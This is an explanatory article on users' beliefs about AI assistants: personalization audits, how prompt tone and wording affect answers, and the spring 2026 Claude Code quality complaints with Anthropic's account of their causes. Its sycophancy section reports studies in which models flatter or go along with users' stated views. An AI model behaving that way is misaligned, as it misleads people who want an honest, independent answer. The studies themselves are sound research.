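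Some answers varied little between participants. Of the 387 who got a usable answer about cuisines, 378 got both Italian and Mexican. Four got Ethiopian, three got Chinese and one got Vietnamese. In a companion survey of 1,200 people, support for personalization was highest for a question about what to make for dinner (66%) and lowest for two questions about Python code (21%). Black participants worried more than White participants about getting both generic and stereotyped answers. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues call this a "double bind", because turning personalization off makes answers more generic and turning it on risks stereotyping.

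The dating-app question provides the best evidence in the audit that information about the user affected the answers, but it also shows how poorly they were tailored. In stateless calls, GPT-4o mini never recommended apps for particular groups. On real ChatGPT accounts, 14 of the 77 queer users got an app aimed at queer people, and 6 of the 189 Black users got BLK, an app for Black singles. But ChatGPT also recommended Grindr, which is mainly for queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom were queer men.

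Location affected the answers more reliably. After the researchers excluded answers that listed only chain restaurants, 59% of the ChatGPT answers and 81% of the Gemini answers were local to the user. Two friends in different cities would therefore get different restaurants even if the assistants had no memories about them. This is still personalization, since the answer depends on information the system has about the user, but people mean much more than this when they say "it knows me".

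### What the audit can't separate

Each participant asked each question only once, so there is no way to tell whether an unusual answer came from the participant's saved memories or from random variation in the assistant's output.

This affects one of the audit's headline results, that assistants generally personalize more than users want. To measure personalization, the researchers took the five most common recommendations for a question, calculated how often people got them on average, and counted the remainder, up to 100%, as personalized. But if five companies each appeared in 90% of stateless answers, the score would be 10% even though no user was involved. The score measures how often people got something other than the usual recommendations, for whatever reason.

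Randomness alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 93% to 35% for Tesla, because the stateless calls were also random, run at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But the real answers differed from the stateless calls in more than the user's data. They came through a consumer product with its own system prompt, possibly its own sampling settings, and sometimes a web search. Also, 162 of the 400 ChatGPT users had no saved memories, so memories can't have caused any of the variety in their answers.

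A more recent study gives some idea of how much the product itself can affect answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and through direct calls to the closest matching models. The tests ran from March to May 2026, with memory and all other personalization switched off and a fresh browser each time. The websites were on average 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the direct calls, and they were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on the websites and 96.9% of the time with direct calls.

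When the researchers added publicly circulated system prompts to the direct calls, the match rate fell to 95.4%, close to that of the websites. So a company's instructions can make answers less repeatable for everyone. It's hard to say what this means for the Tesla figures. Most of the 2026 questions had right answers, and good models usually agree on those. Answers to a request for five companies can vary much more, and the product might have a far larger effect there.

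The audit is also dated. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models, and in spring 2025 ChatGPT still personalized mainly from its memory bank. It now draws on past conversations as well. None of the 2026 studies here repeats the audit with current products, so its finding of little difference by race or gender may understate current differences.

### What happens when the assistant is told who is asking

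Before the field audit, much of the evidence that assistants treat groups differently came from simulated users. A researcher adds a line about identity to the question and compares the answers. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues tried two earlier methods of doing this. In one, the prompt gave a name that Americans associate with a particular race and gender. In the other, it ended with a sentence like "Keep in mind that I am Black".

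With the second method, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of the simulated Black users and 6% of the simulated White users. It recommended *Little Women* to every simulated woman and no simulated man. Gemini's results were similar. ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of the 400 real users, 200 of whom were Black.

The difference in context can explain the gap. In the simulations, the model had only the question and the instruction "Keep in mind that I am Black." A real Black user's account may contain nothing about race, or one line about it among notes on recipes and spreadsheets. The simulated results show what a model does with a stereotype when the prompt supplies one, so they are poor evidence of what happens to ordinary users who ask for a film.

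*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* also tests simulated users with a richer profile, and others with a stranger's chat history placed before the question. The profiles produced even more varied answers than the real accounts did, while the chat histories produced less varied ones.

Entezami and Endres found that a much smaller cue than "keep in mind" can change the answer. They had ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek generate 800 websites from prompts that were identical except for the opening, such as "My name is Robert, and I'm 71" or "My name is Emily, and I'm 24". In a sample of 120 personal sites, DeepSeek listed woodworking as a skill on all 15 of its sites for older men and no others, and knitting or crochet on all 15 for older women and no others. Pink and purple appeared only on women's sites. The code sometimes differed too. ChatGPT wrote shorter personal sites for older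 people, and DeepSeek split online shops into more files for men than for women.

The prompts requested a site showing off the person's hobbies and skills but didn't list any, so the models had to make them up from just a name and age. Stereotypes can influence answers most when a model has so little information. This situation is common, because people introduce themselves in prompts, and a memory feature can supply a name and age even when they don't.

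Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested whether an assistant would infer a user's politics. They opened three new ChatGPT accounts and used custom instructions or memory to give the model, GPT-4o, views typical of Republican or Democratic voters on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They then asked it eight questions on other topics.

The researchers had difficulty getting ChatGPT to save the views to memory. They repeated their statements ten times and it saved none of them. When they discussed abortion with it instead, it saved a note after eight messages. It then saved a plain statement of support for diversity programmes at the first attempt. For the Republican account, 20 messages against those programmes had no effect, and the researchers had to write "Remember that I oppose DEI programs". Users who assume that the assistant remembers whatever they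 tell it, or whatever they repeat, would have been wrong in this case.

Once the views were in place, some answers clearly leaned towards them. Asked how to improve the world, the Republican version with custom instructions suggested church programmes, secure borders and less regulation, while the Democratic version suggested education for girls, action on climate change and human rights. Answers about how climate change affects the world were nearly the same for everybody. The scientific news was also mostly the same, and the general news varied, but not according to political views.

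These contrasts in content are convincing for the questions about improving America and the world. The study's numerical measure is less helpful. It divides the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number of distinct words across both, so identical vocabularies score 1. On average, the Republican and Democratic answers based on memory scored 0.24. The two Democratic answers, one based on memory and one on custom instructions, scored 0.30, but the two Republican ones scored only 0.23. Answers for people with the same politics were therefore more alike than answers for political opponents only among Democrats. The researchers asked most questions only once, so nobody knows what two answers from the same unchanged account would have scored. They did ask the news question twice, and the same account mostly gave different stories on different days.

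### A record of topics more than a portrait

The field audit found a lot of variety between people and very little between groups. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an experiment that removed chance from the models' answers. The researchers took about 34,500 real English conversations between people and language models, from two collections in which the users had described themselves. To the end of each conversation they added new questions, such as what salary to ask for in a job offer or whether to see a doctor about poor sleep. They tested three models that anyone can download and always took the most likely next word, so the same conversation always led to the same answer.

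Changing the earlier conversation could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000 and the share of "yes" answers to the yes-or-no questions by up to 50 percentage points. The differences between groups were much smaller. Where the salary gap was significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average and $571 at most. On the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 2.5 answers out of 50.

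The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the answer. In the salary questions, for example, whether the user had been discussing a job search or travel mattered more than their age or gender. Some groups discuss certain topics more than others do, which could explain part of the small gaps between groups.

The models were also bad at inferring who the user was. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven facts about each user from a conversation. For five of them, including age, education and religion, it did no better than always guessing the most common answer. It did better only on gender and on how well the person spoke English.

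This suggests a better version of the folk theory. "It knows what kind of person I am" is mostly wrong for these models, while "it's still influenced by what we were just talking about" is right, sometimes to a worrying degree. A user who asks about salaries straight after planning a holiday may get a different figure from one who starts a new chat, for reasons that have nothing to do with what either of them is worth. (The $20,000 is an extreme, and these models had to answer at once, with a single number or a "yes" or "no". Consumer assistants can reason first, and their memory features insert short notes rather than a whole old conversation, so the effect across separate chats could be quite different.)

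Even when the assistant does use real facts about a person, the answer isn't reliably better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions, one written with their memories and one without. Across about 1,000 comparisons, they didn't consistently prefer the answers with memories, and sometimes they strongly preferred the one that ignored their personal context. Automated graders chose the answers with memories substantially more often than the users did. A company that relied on such graders could rate its memory feature more highly than its customers do.

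### Whether users can tell

The people in Entezami and Endres's study were good at noticing when ChatGPT used facts about them, because they could recognize their own degrees and hobbies. All 13 who noticed personalization gave examples of content, and nobody mentioned the layout, colours or code. Entezami and Endres think participants missed tailoring in these features, because the researchers' own generated websites had varied in all three. That's possible, but the participants' sites provide little evidence for it. Most people chose their own colours, and the three who didn't got blue and white, like most of the generated sites, so those colours may have been a default rather than tailoring.

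Reading the list of saved memories gives users more information, but not always enough to change their minds. In the field audit, 91% of participants said they would keep using the feature after looking through their memory banks. By the end, after seeing 13 answers from a personalized account, only 26% wanted to keep personalization on. Among Gemini users, the share fell from 92% to 27%. Many of these participants had seen mostly ordinary recommendations, so they may have been reacting to the idea of personalization, which the study had emphasized throughout the session, as much as to the answers.

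The most natural check, asking the assistant what it knows, is unreliable. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had participants ask the assistant whether it knew their name, because the researchers could verify the reply. ChatGPT told 97 (39%) of the 251 people who had put their name in its custom instructions that it didn't know their name. It gave a name in reply to 36 of the 149 people who had not put one there, and 15 of those names were wrong. Gemini told 333 of its 400 users in the study that it didn't know their name, although the researchers thought it likely had access to it.

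Neither a denial nor a confident reply therefore shows whether the assistant has information about the user. Saved memories can also be wrong, even if most are accurate. One participant in the audit read their list of memories and reported that none of it was true, including the name, age and job. "I have no idea where it got that from," the participant wrote.

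## The belief that the answer depends on how the question is worded

When an answer disappoints, users naturally look first at how they worded the question, because wording is the thing they control most directly among those that make answers differ. They can't see everything an assistant has stored about them, but they can reread their question, change it and try again.

Good evidence supports this belief. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a model often fails at a task but succeeds when the user rewords the request slightly. At the time, just telling a model to "think step by step" could let it solve whole categories of maths and reasoning problems that it would otherwise fail.

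Guides also teach prompting, or writing instructions for a model, as a skill. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey for users, calls it "a highly systematic and skillful process" and warns that someone who simply asks for the best time of year to visit Paris might get a hasty, general answer. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a need for dedicated prompting experts, because being able to type in ordinary language creates the illusion that anyone can prompt well.

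What researchers disagree about is how much wording matters and whether any particular wording reliably helps.

### Tips, threats and magic phrases

Some people think an assistant works better if they are polite to it. Others threaten it, promise it money or give it a role ("You are an expert tax lawyer"), and some collect phrases that are supposed to produce better answers. The idea of tipping spread through social media. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) took it from a post and tested prompt endings that ranged from "I won't tip by the way" to a promise of $1,000 for a perfect response.

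Some people write "please" to AI assistants for reasons other than getting a better answer. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, mention habit and a kind of "futuristic caution" as possible motives. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that politeness costs the company tens of millions of dollars a year and called it "money well spent".

Users seldom test their ideas about wording in a way that could prove them wrong. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that people without AI expertise tried prompts opportunistically rather than systematically, and tended to overgeneralize. For example, someone might add "this is very important to my career", get one good answer and keep using the phrase without checking whether the answer would have been as good without it.

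Assistants also do little to help people find out which part of a prompt mattered. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people used an assistant to get help with software. They had prompting guidelines but called them "not necessary", since it was faster to keep changing their own prompts. Only two people broke the task into steps, and they got the output they wanted. One participant complained of "not being sure if my prompt was ok or not". Another found prompting easy because the model "was accepting anything I typed". Both comments describe the same problem, that an assistant replies fluently to almost any prompt, where a traditional program would reject a bad command.

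### How requests to ChatGPT have changed

Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. AI models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels.

The share of requests that included words like "please", "thank you" or "hello" fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. People also spelled out less of what they wanted. Among prompts that gave ChatGPT a task rather than asked a factual question, the share that named the action ("translate", "summarize") fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. More of the later prompts were fragments like "to English", or an essay or some code with no instruction. Follow-up messages such as "Continue" account for part of this change, but even among opening messages the share fell from 67.6% to 55.4%.

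Šekrst and Karlić infer that users no longer treat ChatGPT as a program that interprets requests literally and needs explicit commands, and now rely on it to work out what they mean. They read the decline in politeness as a sign that users see it more as a tool and less as someone to talk to. If they are right, ordinary users have been moving away from the belief that a request needs exact wording, even as guides teach it.

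The prompts fit this reading but can't confirm it, because nobody asked the users what they thought. ChatGPT had far more users in 2025, so the later prompts may come from different kinds of people. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge this, and also that the chats people share may be unusual. Their measures also overlap, because they count "could you" as a politeness marker. Requests in the form of a question ("Can you translate this?") fell from 83 to 51, so some of the drop in politeness may only reflect people phrasing fewer requests as questions.

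A preliminary sample from Reddit communities where people swap prompting advice showed the opposite result. People may pick up the belief that careful wording matters mostly from other enthusiasts.

### How much small changes matter

Early research seemed to show that almost any change to a prompt could matter. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how GPT-3's performance varied drastically with the phrasing of the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarizes several later studies. Sclar and colleagues measured how much scores moved when they changed only separators, capital letters and spacing. Mizrahi and colleagues ran more than 6.5 million tests on 20 models and found that paraphrasing the instructions even changed which model scored highest. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with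 its best.

The gap in results between the best and worst prompts grows with the number of prompts researchers try, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a user rewords a question once, even though a large gap makes belief in magic phrases look reasonable.

The scoring may also have exaggerated the effect. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) points out that benchmarks often use simple rules to find the answer in a model's reply, which can mark correct replies as wrong. For example, if a rule accepts only the letter B and a new prompt leads the model to write out the text of option B instead, the score drops although the answer hasn't changed. When the researchers had a language model judge the replies, scores and rankings became much more stable. A human reader would have understood both replies, so users don't see the part of the effect that comes from scoring.

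The wording of a prompt can also change the verdicts of AI judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models on ten pairs of responses, using two prompts that were meant to be equivalent. One model preferred the same response under both prompts in eight cases, and the other in seven. With only ten pairs, this is a rough estimate, and the prompts differed in more than style because one also included step-by-step instructions.

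More recent tests of the models themselves give mixed results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat, and found no statistically reliable change in their choices across 262 paraphrased prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that every model it tested was still sensitive to changes in the input. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much performance as freely downloadable models did from altered words or added surrounding text, though padding the prompt affected it less.

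The two results are compatible because the paraphrases had to satisfy two judges and so kept the question's meaning, while altering words or adding text may change it. A user who carefully rephrases a clear question can usually expect the same answer, but a careless rewrite is more likely to produce a different one.

### Politeness, rudeness and threats

Experiments on politeness have had conflicting results. Yin and colleagues (2024) reported that rude prompts often led to worse performance, although very polite ones didn't reliably help. Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found the reverse in *Mind Your Tone*, where GPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. The test had only 50 questions, so the difference was two questions.

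The advantage of rudeness almost disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer study also called *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the test. On the same number of questions, GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones. They also tried 570 questions from a standard benchmark, adding flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." These were the percentages of correct answers:

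| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |

Threats raised one model's score by 1.3 points and lowered another's by 11. All the large changes were in the two smallest of the four models, and none of the four is a current flagship, so today's best assistants may react less. For three of the models, the statistical tests compared ten repeats of the same questions. This rules out random variation between repeats as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the differences would hold for other questions.

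Nobody could discover most of these effects from everyday use. A user would have to ask roughly 6,000 questions in each tone to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point drop that threats caused in GPT-4o, at the usual 5% significance level. Even detecting the 11-point drop in GPT-5 nano would take more than 200 questions in each tone. A user who is sure that politeness or threats improve answers almost certainly got the idea from a handful of them.

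Researchers can pick up such habits too. Dobariya and Kumar introduced their questions with "Completely forget this session so far, and start afresh", although each question went to the model in a separate call, so there was probably no session to forget. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same answers in every run, they suggested that it "maintains its state". More likely, the model strongly favoured one letter on each question, or the service reused stored replies.

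Other studies also find that tone has small effects. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but few of the differences were statistically significant, and none of those were for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On professional law questions, rudeness lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by about two points. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that adding human-written encouragement changed accuracy by about 2%, and adding expressions of insecurity had no effect.

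A small average effect can hide larger effects on individual questions. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and that it's hard to predict which for a particular question. A user who is polite and one who isn't could therefore both have real examples of their approach working.

The best tone may also depend on the language. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. They started from their own belief, based on experience, that being rude got them less useful answers. Their prompts ranged from friendly ("Could you please help me understand...") and apologetic ("I am sorry to bother you, but...") to plain commands, challenges ("Seriously? You don't already know...") and condescension.

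In English, the five models averaged highest on plain commands, at 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowest on friendly requests, at 0.60. In Spanish, all five scored highest when the user challenged them, averaging 0.59, compared with 0.50 for friendly requests. In Hindi, apologetic requests had the highest average, but only two of the models scored highest with them.

Mehta and colleagues also report that politeness improves quality by up to 11%. That gain seems to come mainly from the tone of the earlier conversation rather than the tone of the request itself, since Llama 3 scored 0.639 in English after a polite history and 0.578 after a rude one. The scores need caution because they average eight automatic measures of the text, such as coherence and readability, none of which measures whether the answer is true. The readability formula was also designed for English, so it is a poor guide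 to Hindi or Spanish.

Threats can also change whether a model says it can't answer. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models had to extract facts about people from texts, and the right response was "cannot determine" when the text didn't contain the fact. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna gave this kind of response 67.7% of the time. When the prompt included a threat about evaluation, the rate fell to 49.8%, because the model more often supplied facts it recalled about a famous person. The recalled facts were almost always correct, so a user might well think the threat had worked. With an obscure name, the same threat could produce a guess.

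### Promising money or assigning a role

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) also tested promises of money, using 23 recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. In some runs the prompt promised payment for each correct answer. The promise had no detectable effect. The models always got the addition right, so the promise couldn't have helped there, but they solved only 25% of the Sudokus, which left room to improve. With 20 runs per task for each model, the experiment could have missed a small effect on any one model.

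Belotti and colleagues also told the models to behave like human participants, which made no difference either. This is only weak evidence about role instructions in general, because a role such as "You are an expert tax lawyer" specifies a particular kind of competence and indicates that the user wants statutes and exceptions instead of a friendly summary. A role may well change the style and content of an answer without making it more accurate.

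### When new wording adds new information

These experiments try to change a question's style while keeping its content fixed, but users often change both. Someone who rewrites the Paris question might add that they hate crowds and are bringing a toddler, and the better answer they get is due more to these details than to the new wording.

In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning coders and found that they struggled to write and edit prompts. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested whether this was because students lack the technical vocabulary or because they don't realize how much information the model needs. They found that missing information mattered more. When a student rewords a prompt and gets a better answer, the added information is therefore a better explanation than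 the change in wording.

Rewording a question can also reveal who the user is or what they hope to hear, and models tend to go along with those hopes. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with or flatters the user instead of giving an independent answer.

In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of the same claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to every version, and two AI judges scored the responses for sycophancy. Responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher than responses to questions. Among the statements, "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more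 than a plain assertion.

Part of the 24-point difference may come from the scoring. The judges looked for behavior such as agreeing too much and avoiding disagreement, and a neutral question gives a model nothing to agree with. The differences between the kinds of statement are harder to explain this way, because every statement contains a claim.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to drink coffee or tea, and allowed only yes or no answers to avoid needing AI judges. Parikh asked about both options so that a model's own preference would cancel out. On average, the models said yes 48% of the time to questions like "Is coffee the better choice?" They agreed 41% of the time when the wording was "Coffee is the better choice, right?" and 68% of the time when "maybe?" replaced "right?" The models therefore agreed more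 with a hesitant user than with a confident one. One reason is that "maybe" makes a weaker claim, which a model can accept for both drinks. But the gap between "maybe" and "right" was still about 21 points when the question was whether the user should go with an option, where this matters less.

Newer models generally resisted "right?" more than older ones did, which could suggest that companies have trained them not to give in to leading questions. But when the user announced a decision first ("I've settled on coffee. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often than usual after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on". Both wordings show what the user prefers, so Parikh concludes that the models are responding to the form of the request. The difference between old and new models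 also depended on the comparison, as both resisted "right?" in the version about going with an option.

Stating a view increased agreement in both Parikh's study and the one by Dubois and colleagues, even though Parikh's hesitant users might seem to contradict Dubois and colleagues' finding that sycophancy increased when people sounded surer. Parikh adds that a short tag at the end of a sentence can work against the view it expresses.

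Expressing distress affects agreement less than asking for reassurance does. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, presented the same situations to nine freely downloadable models with different social cues. In a check on a subset of items, asking for reassurance raised agreement by 22 percentage points when users made unsupported statements and by 15 points when they described disputes in which an online community had already judged them to be in the wrong. Saying that the situation was painful lowered agreement by about 1 point for the statements and raised it by about 5 points for the disputes. Asking for an independent judgment lowered it by 20 points for the statements but by only 4 for the disputes.

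Sycophancy varies by subject in real conversations too. Willison quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic, whose automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance from Claude. The share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These figures don't measure the effect of wording, but people asking about a partner have often already taken a side, and they may find it hard to describe the quarrel neutrally.

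### Which wording beliefs hold up

Users are right that wording affects the answer, but the popular tricks are mostly not the way to get a better one. Adding missing information is the change most likely to help. Among changes of phrasing, leaving out the answer one hopes for has the best evidence. These effects are large and have a clear explanation.

The effects of politeness, rudeness, flattery and threats vary by model and question. In these tests, rudeness and threats carry more risk than benefit. Politeness takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible habit, but it is a poor explanation for why an answer improved. Promising a tip has no detectable effect on recent models. Phrases that worked on an older model may also stop being useful. For example, many assistants now think step by step before answering, even without being told to.

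Dubois and colleagues found that telling models to turn the user's statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic. Users can do this themselves by typing a question instead of a statement.

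## The belief that the company has changed or is steering the assistant

Users who send the same prompt as last month and get a worse answer can't attribute the difference to wording, and many blame the company. Some believe it has quietly made the assistant worse, usually to save money. They call the assistant "nerfed", a video game term for a weapon or character that the game's makers have weakened. Others believe the company tells the assistant what to say, and they use this to explain political slant, refusals and disagreements between rival assistants.

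Both beliefs are plausible, since companies can change an assistant without telling anyone, but users usually can't verify them. In spring 2026, however, one company published a detailed account of what it had changed.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and writes out its reasoning before it acts. Some people use it all day on similar work, and it keeps logs, so they can notice a change more easily than someone who uses ChatGPT once a week.

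By early April, complaints had spread across GitHub, X and Reddit. VentureBeat (2026) reports that users found Claude more likely to abandon tasks midway and contradict itself. Some called this "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, much of the speculation was that Anthropic had cut Claude back to control costs or to free up computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing.

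Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, posted one of the most detailed complaints on April 2. It drew on 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file). Laurenzo argued that since February Claude had reasoned much less, stopped early more often, chosen the "simplest fix", and tended to edit code before researching it.

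Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. He said one of the February changes only hid the reasoning from the screen. Two other changes had probably affected what users saw. On February 9, Anthropic had made "adaptive thinking" the default, which lets the model decide how much to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. Users could raise the effort again with a command. Cherny replied "This is false" to the charge that Anthropic had secretly nerfed Claude Code, saying that the list of updates and a message inside the program had both announced the lower setting. On April 11, another employee, Thariq Shihipar, said Anthropic doesn't degrade its models to cope with demand and had found no evidence for the strongest claims.

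Some users felt the company was blaming them. One wrote on the forum Hacker News, "It's better PR to close issues and tell users they're holding it wrong".

On April 23 the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

| What Anthropic did | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
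| Cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug cleared it again at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test |

The second change shows how an assistant can get worse while its weights stay the same. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the context so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to drop the old reasoning once, when a user returned after a long break, but a bug kept dropping it for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with almost no record of its reasons.

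The bug also stopped the service from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. But on the same day, March 26, the company announced tighter limits for peak hours and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Either the bug or the new limits could explain why someone ran out early that week, but users had heard only about the new limits.

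The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing it. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug, which had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Weeks of testing had also shown no problem with the word limits. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

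### What users got right, and what they couldn't check

Users were right that something had changed. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", but that the cause was the software around the models.

According to Anthropic, the changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, which programmers use to send requests directly to the model. If so, the same models were working normally through the API, which contradicts the belief that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model itself.

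But the denial is narrower than it seems, because Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort on purpose and acknowledges in its report that more thinking generally gives better output. All three changes were also meant to save time or tokens (the pieces of text companies use to measure usage and cost). Anthropic said lowering the effort would help users, whose screens sometimes seemed to freeze while Claude was thinking and whose limits would last longer at medium effort. Less reasoning also needs less computing power, so the company's explanation and the users' theory about cost both fit the change, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each motive counted.

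*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes customers who felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies and, even after its report, still believed that a shortage of computing power was the real cause. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, but said that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes.

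The dates don't fully match either. Laurenzo put the start of the decline in February, but the first change in Anthropic's report came on March 4. Adaptive thinking could explain the difference. One Hacker News user understood Cherny to be saying that it had a bug and gave some tasks too little reasoning, but the April report lists no such bug. Shihipar said that changes to how Claude's thinking was summarized had skewed some users' measurements. That could explain the apparent fall in reasoning, but it's a poor explanation for the shift from research to editing, which is visible in Claude's actions.

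A user who analysed logs of nearly 120,000 requests found another real change. In early March, Anthropic had cut how long it stored some text for reuse from an hour to five minutes. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the change was deliberate, but denied that it made the product more expensive overall, since storing text for an hour costs more at the start.

When the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about this, it replied that Anthropic had reduced default thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai", but that claims of secret nerfing were overstated. In its report, Anthropic mentions no change to claude.ai, the ordinary chat site. A model has no access to its maker's settings unless they are in its context, and if it searches the web for them, it may find the same rumours as the person asking.

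### The benchmark that seemed to prove it

On April 12 BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, posted that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3% and from second place to tenth. It presented this as proof that the model "is nerfed". The post spread widely, probably because a falling score looks more objective than a programmer's impression.

Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher outside Anthropic, pointed out that the first run had only six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, Claude's score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. A change that small could easily be chance, especially as BridgeMind hadn't repeated the tests.

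The new tasks can account for nearly all of the fall. If every task counts equally, a score of 85.4% on the six old tasks and 68.3% overall means that Claude averaged about 64% on the 24 new ones. Had it scored 87.6% on the old tasks again, its overall result would still have been only 68.7%. (This assumes that the figures measure the same thing, which is uncertain, because the first run has a score of 83.3% in one account and 87.6% in the other.)

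The timing also casts doubt on BridgeMind's claim. By April 12 Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the bug, and it didn't add the word limits until April 16. Unless BridgeMind ran its test some days before posting, it tested Claude when none of the known problems was in effect.

Other figures from that month are no more convincing. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that the new Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The rate was 51% for the older Opus 4.1, 50% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and around 30% for OpenAI's models. This is evidence of a lasting weakness in Claude, not of a sudden decline.

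A user on Google's developer forum ran a much better test. *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade* describes a coding program that began cutting off long answers after an update. The problem disappeared when the user went back to the previous version. It returned with the update and disappeared again with a second downgrade, while the model and prompts stayed the same. This is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it can't show whether the company was trying to cut costs, as the user suspected it might be. People who use an assistant through a website usually can't run this test because they can't go back to an earlier version.

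### How often people think an assistant has got worse

Two large studies of Reddit show how common such complaints are, though neither measured the assistants themselves. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts written in 20 communities between October 2022 and December 2025. They compared posts from equal periods before and after each new model's release. A language model labelled the themes, including a perceived drop in quality, speed or reliability.

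They looked closely at eight releases. After three of them, this theme was among the five that grew most, each time for different reasons.

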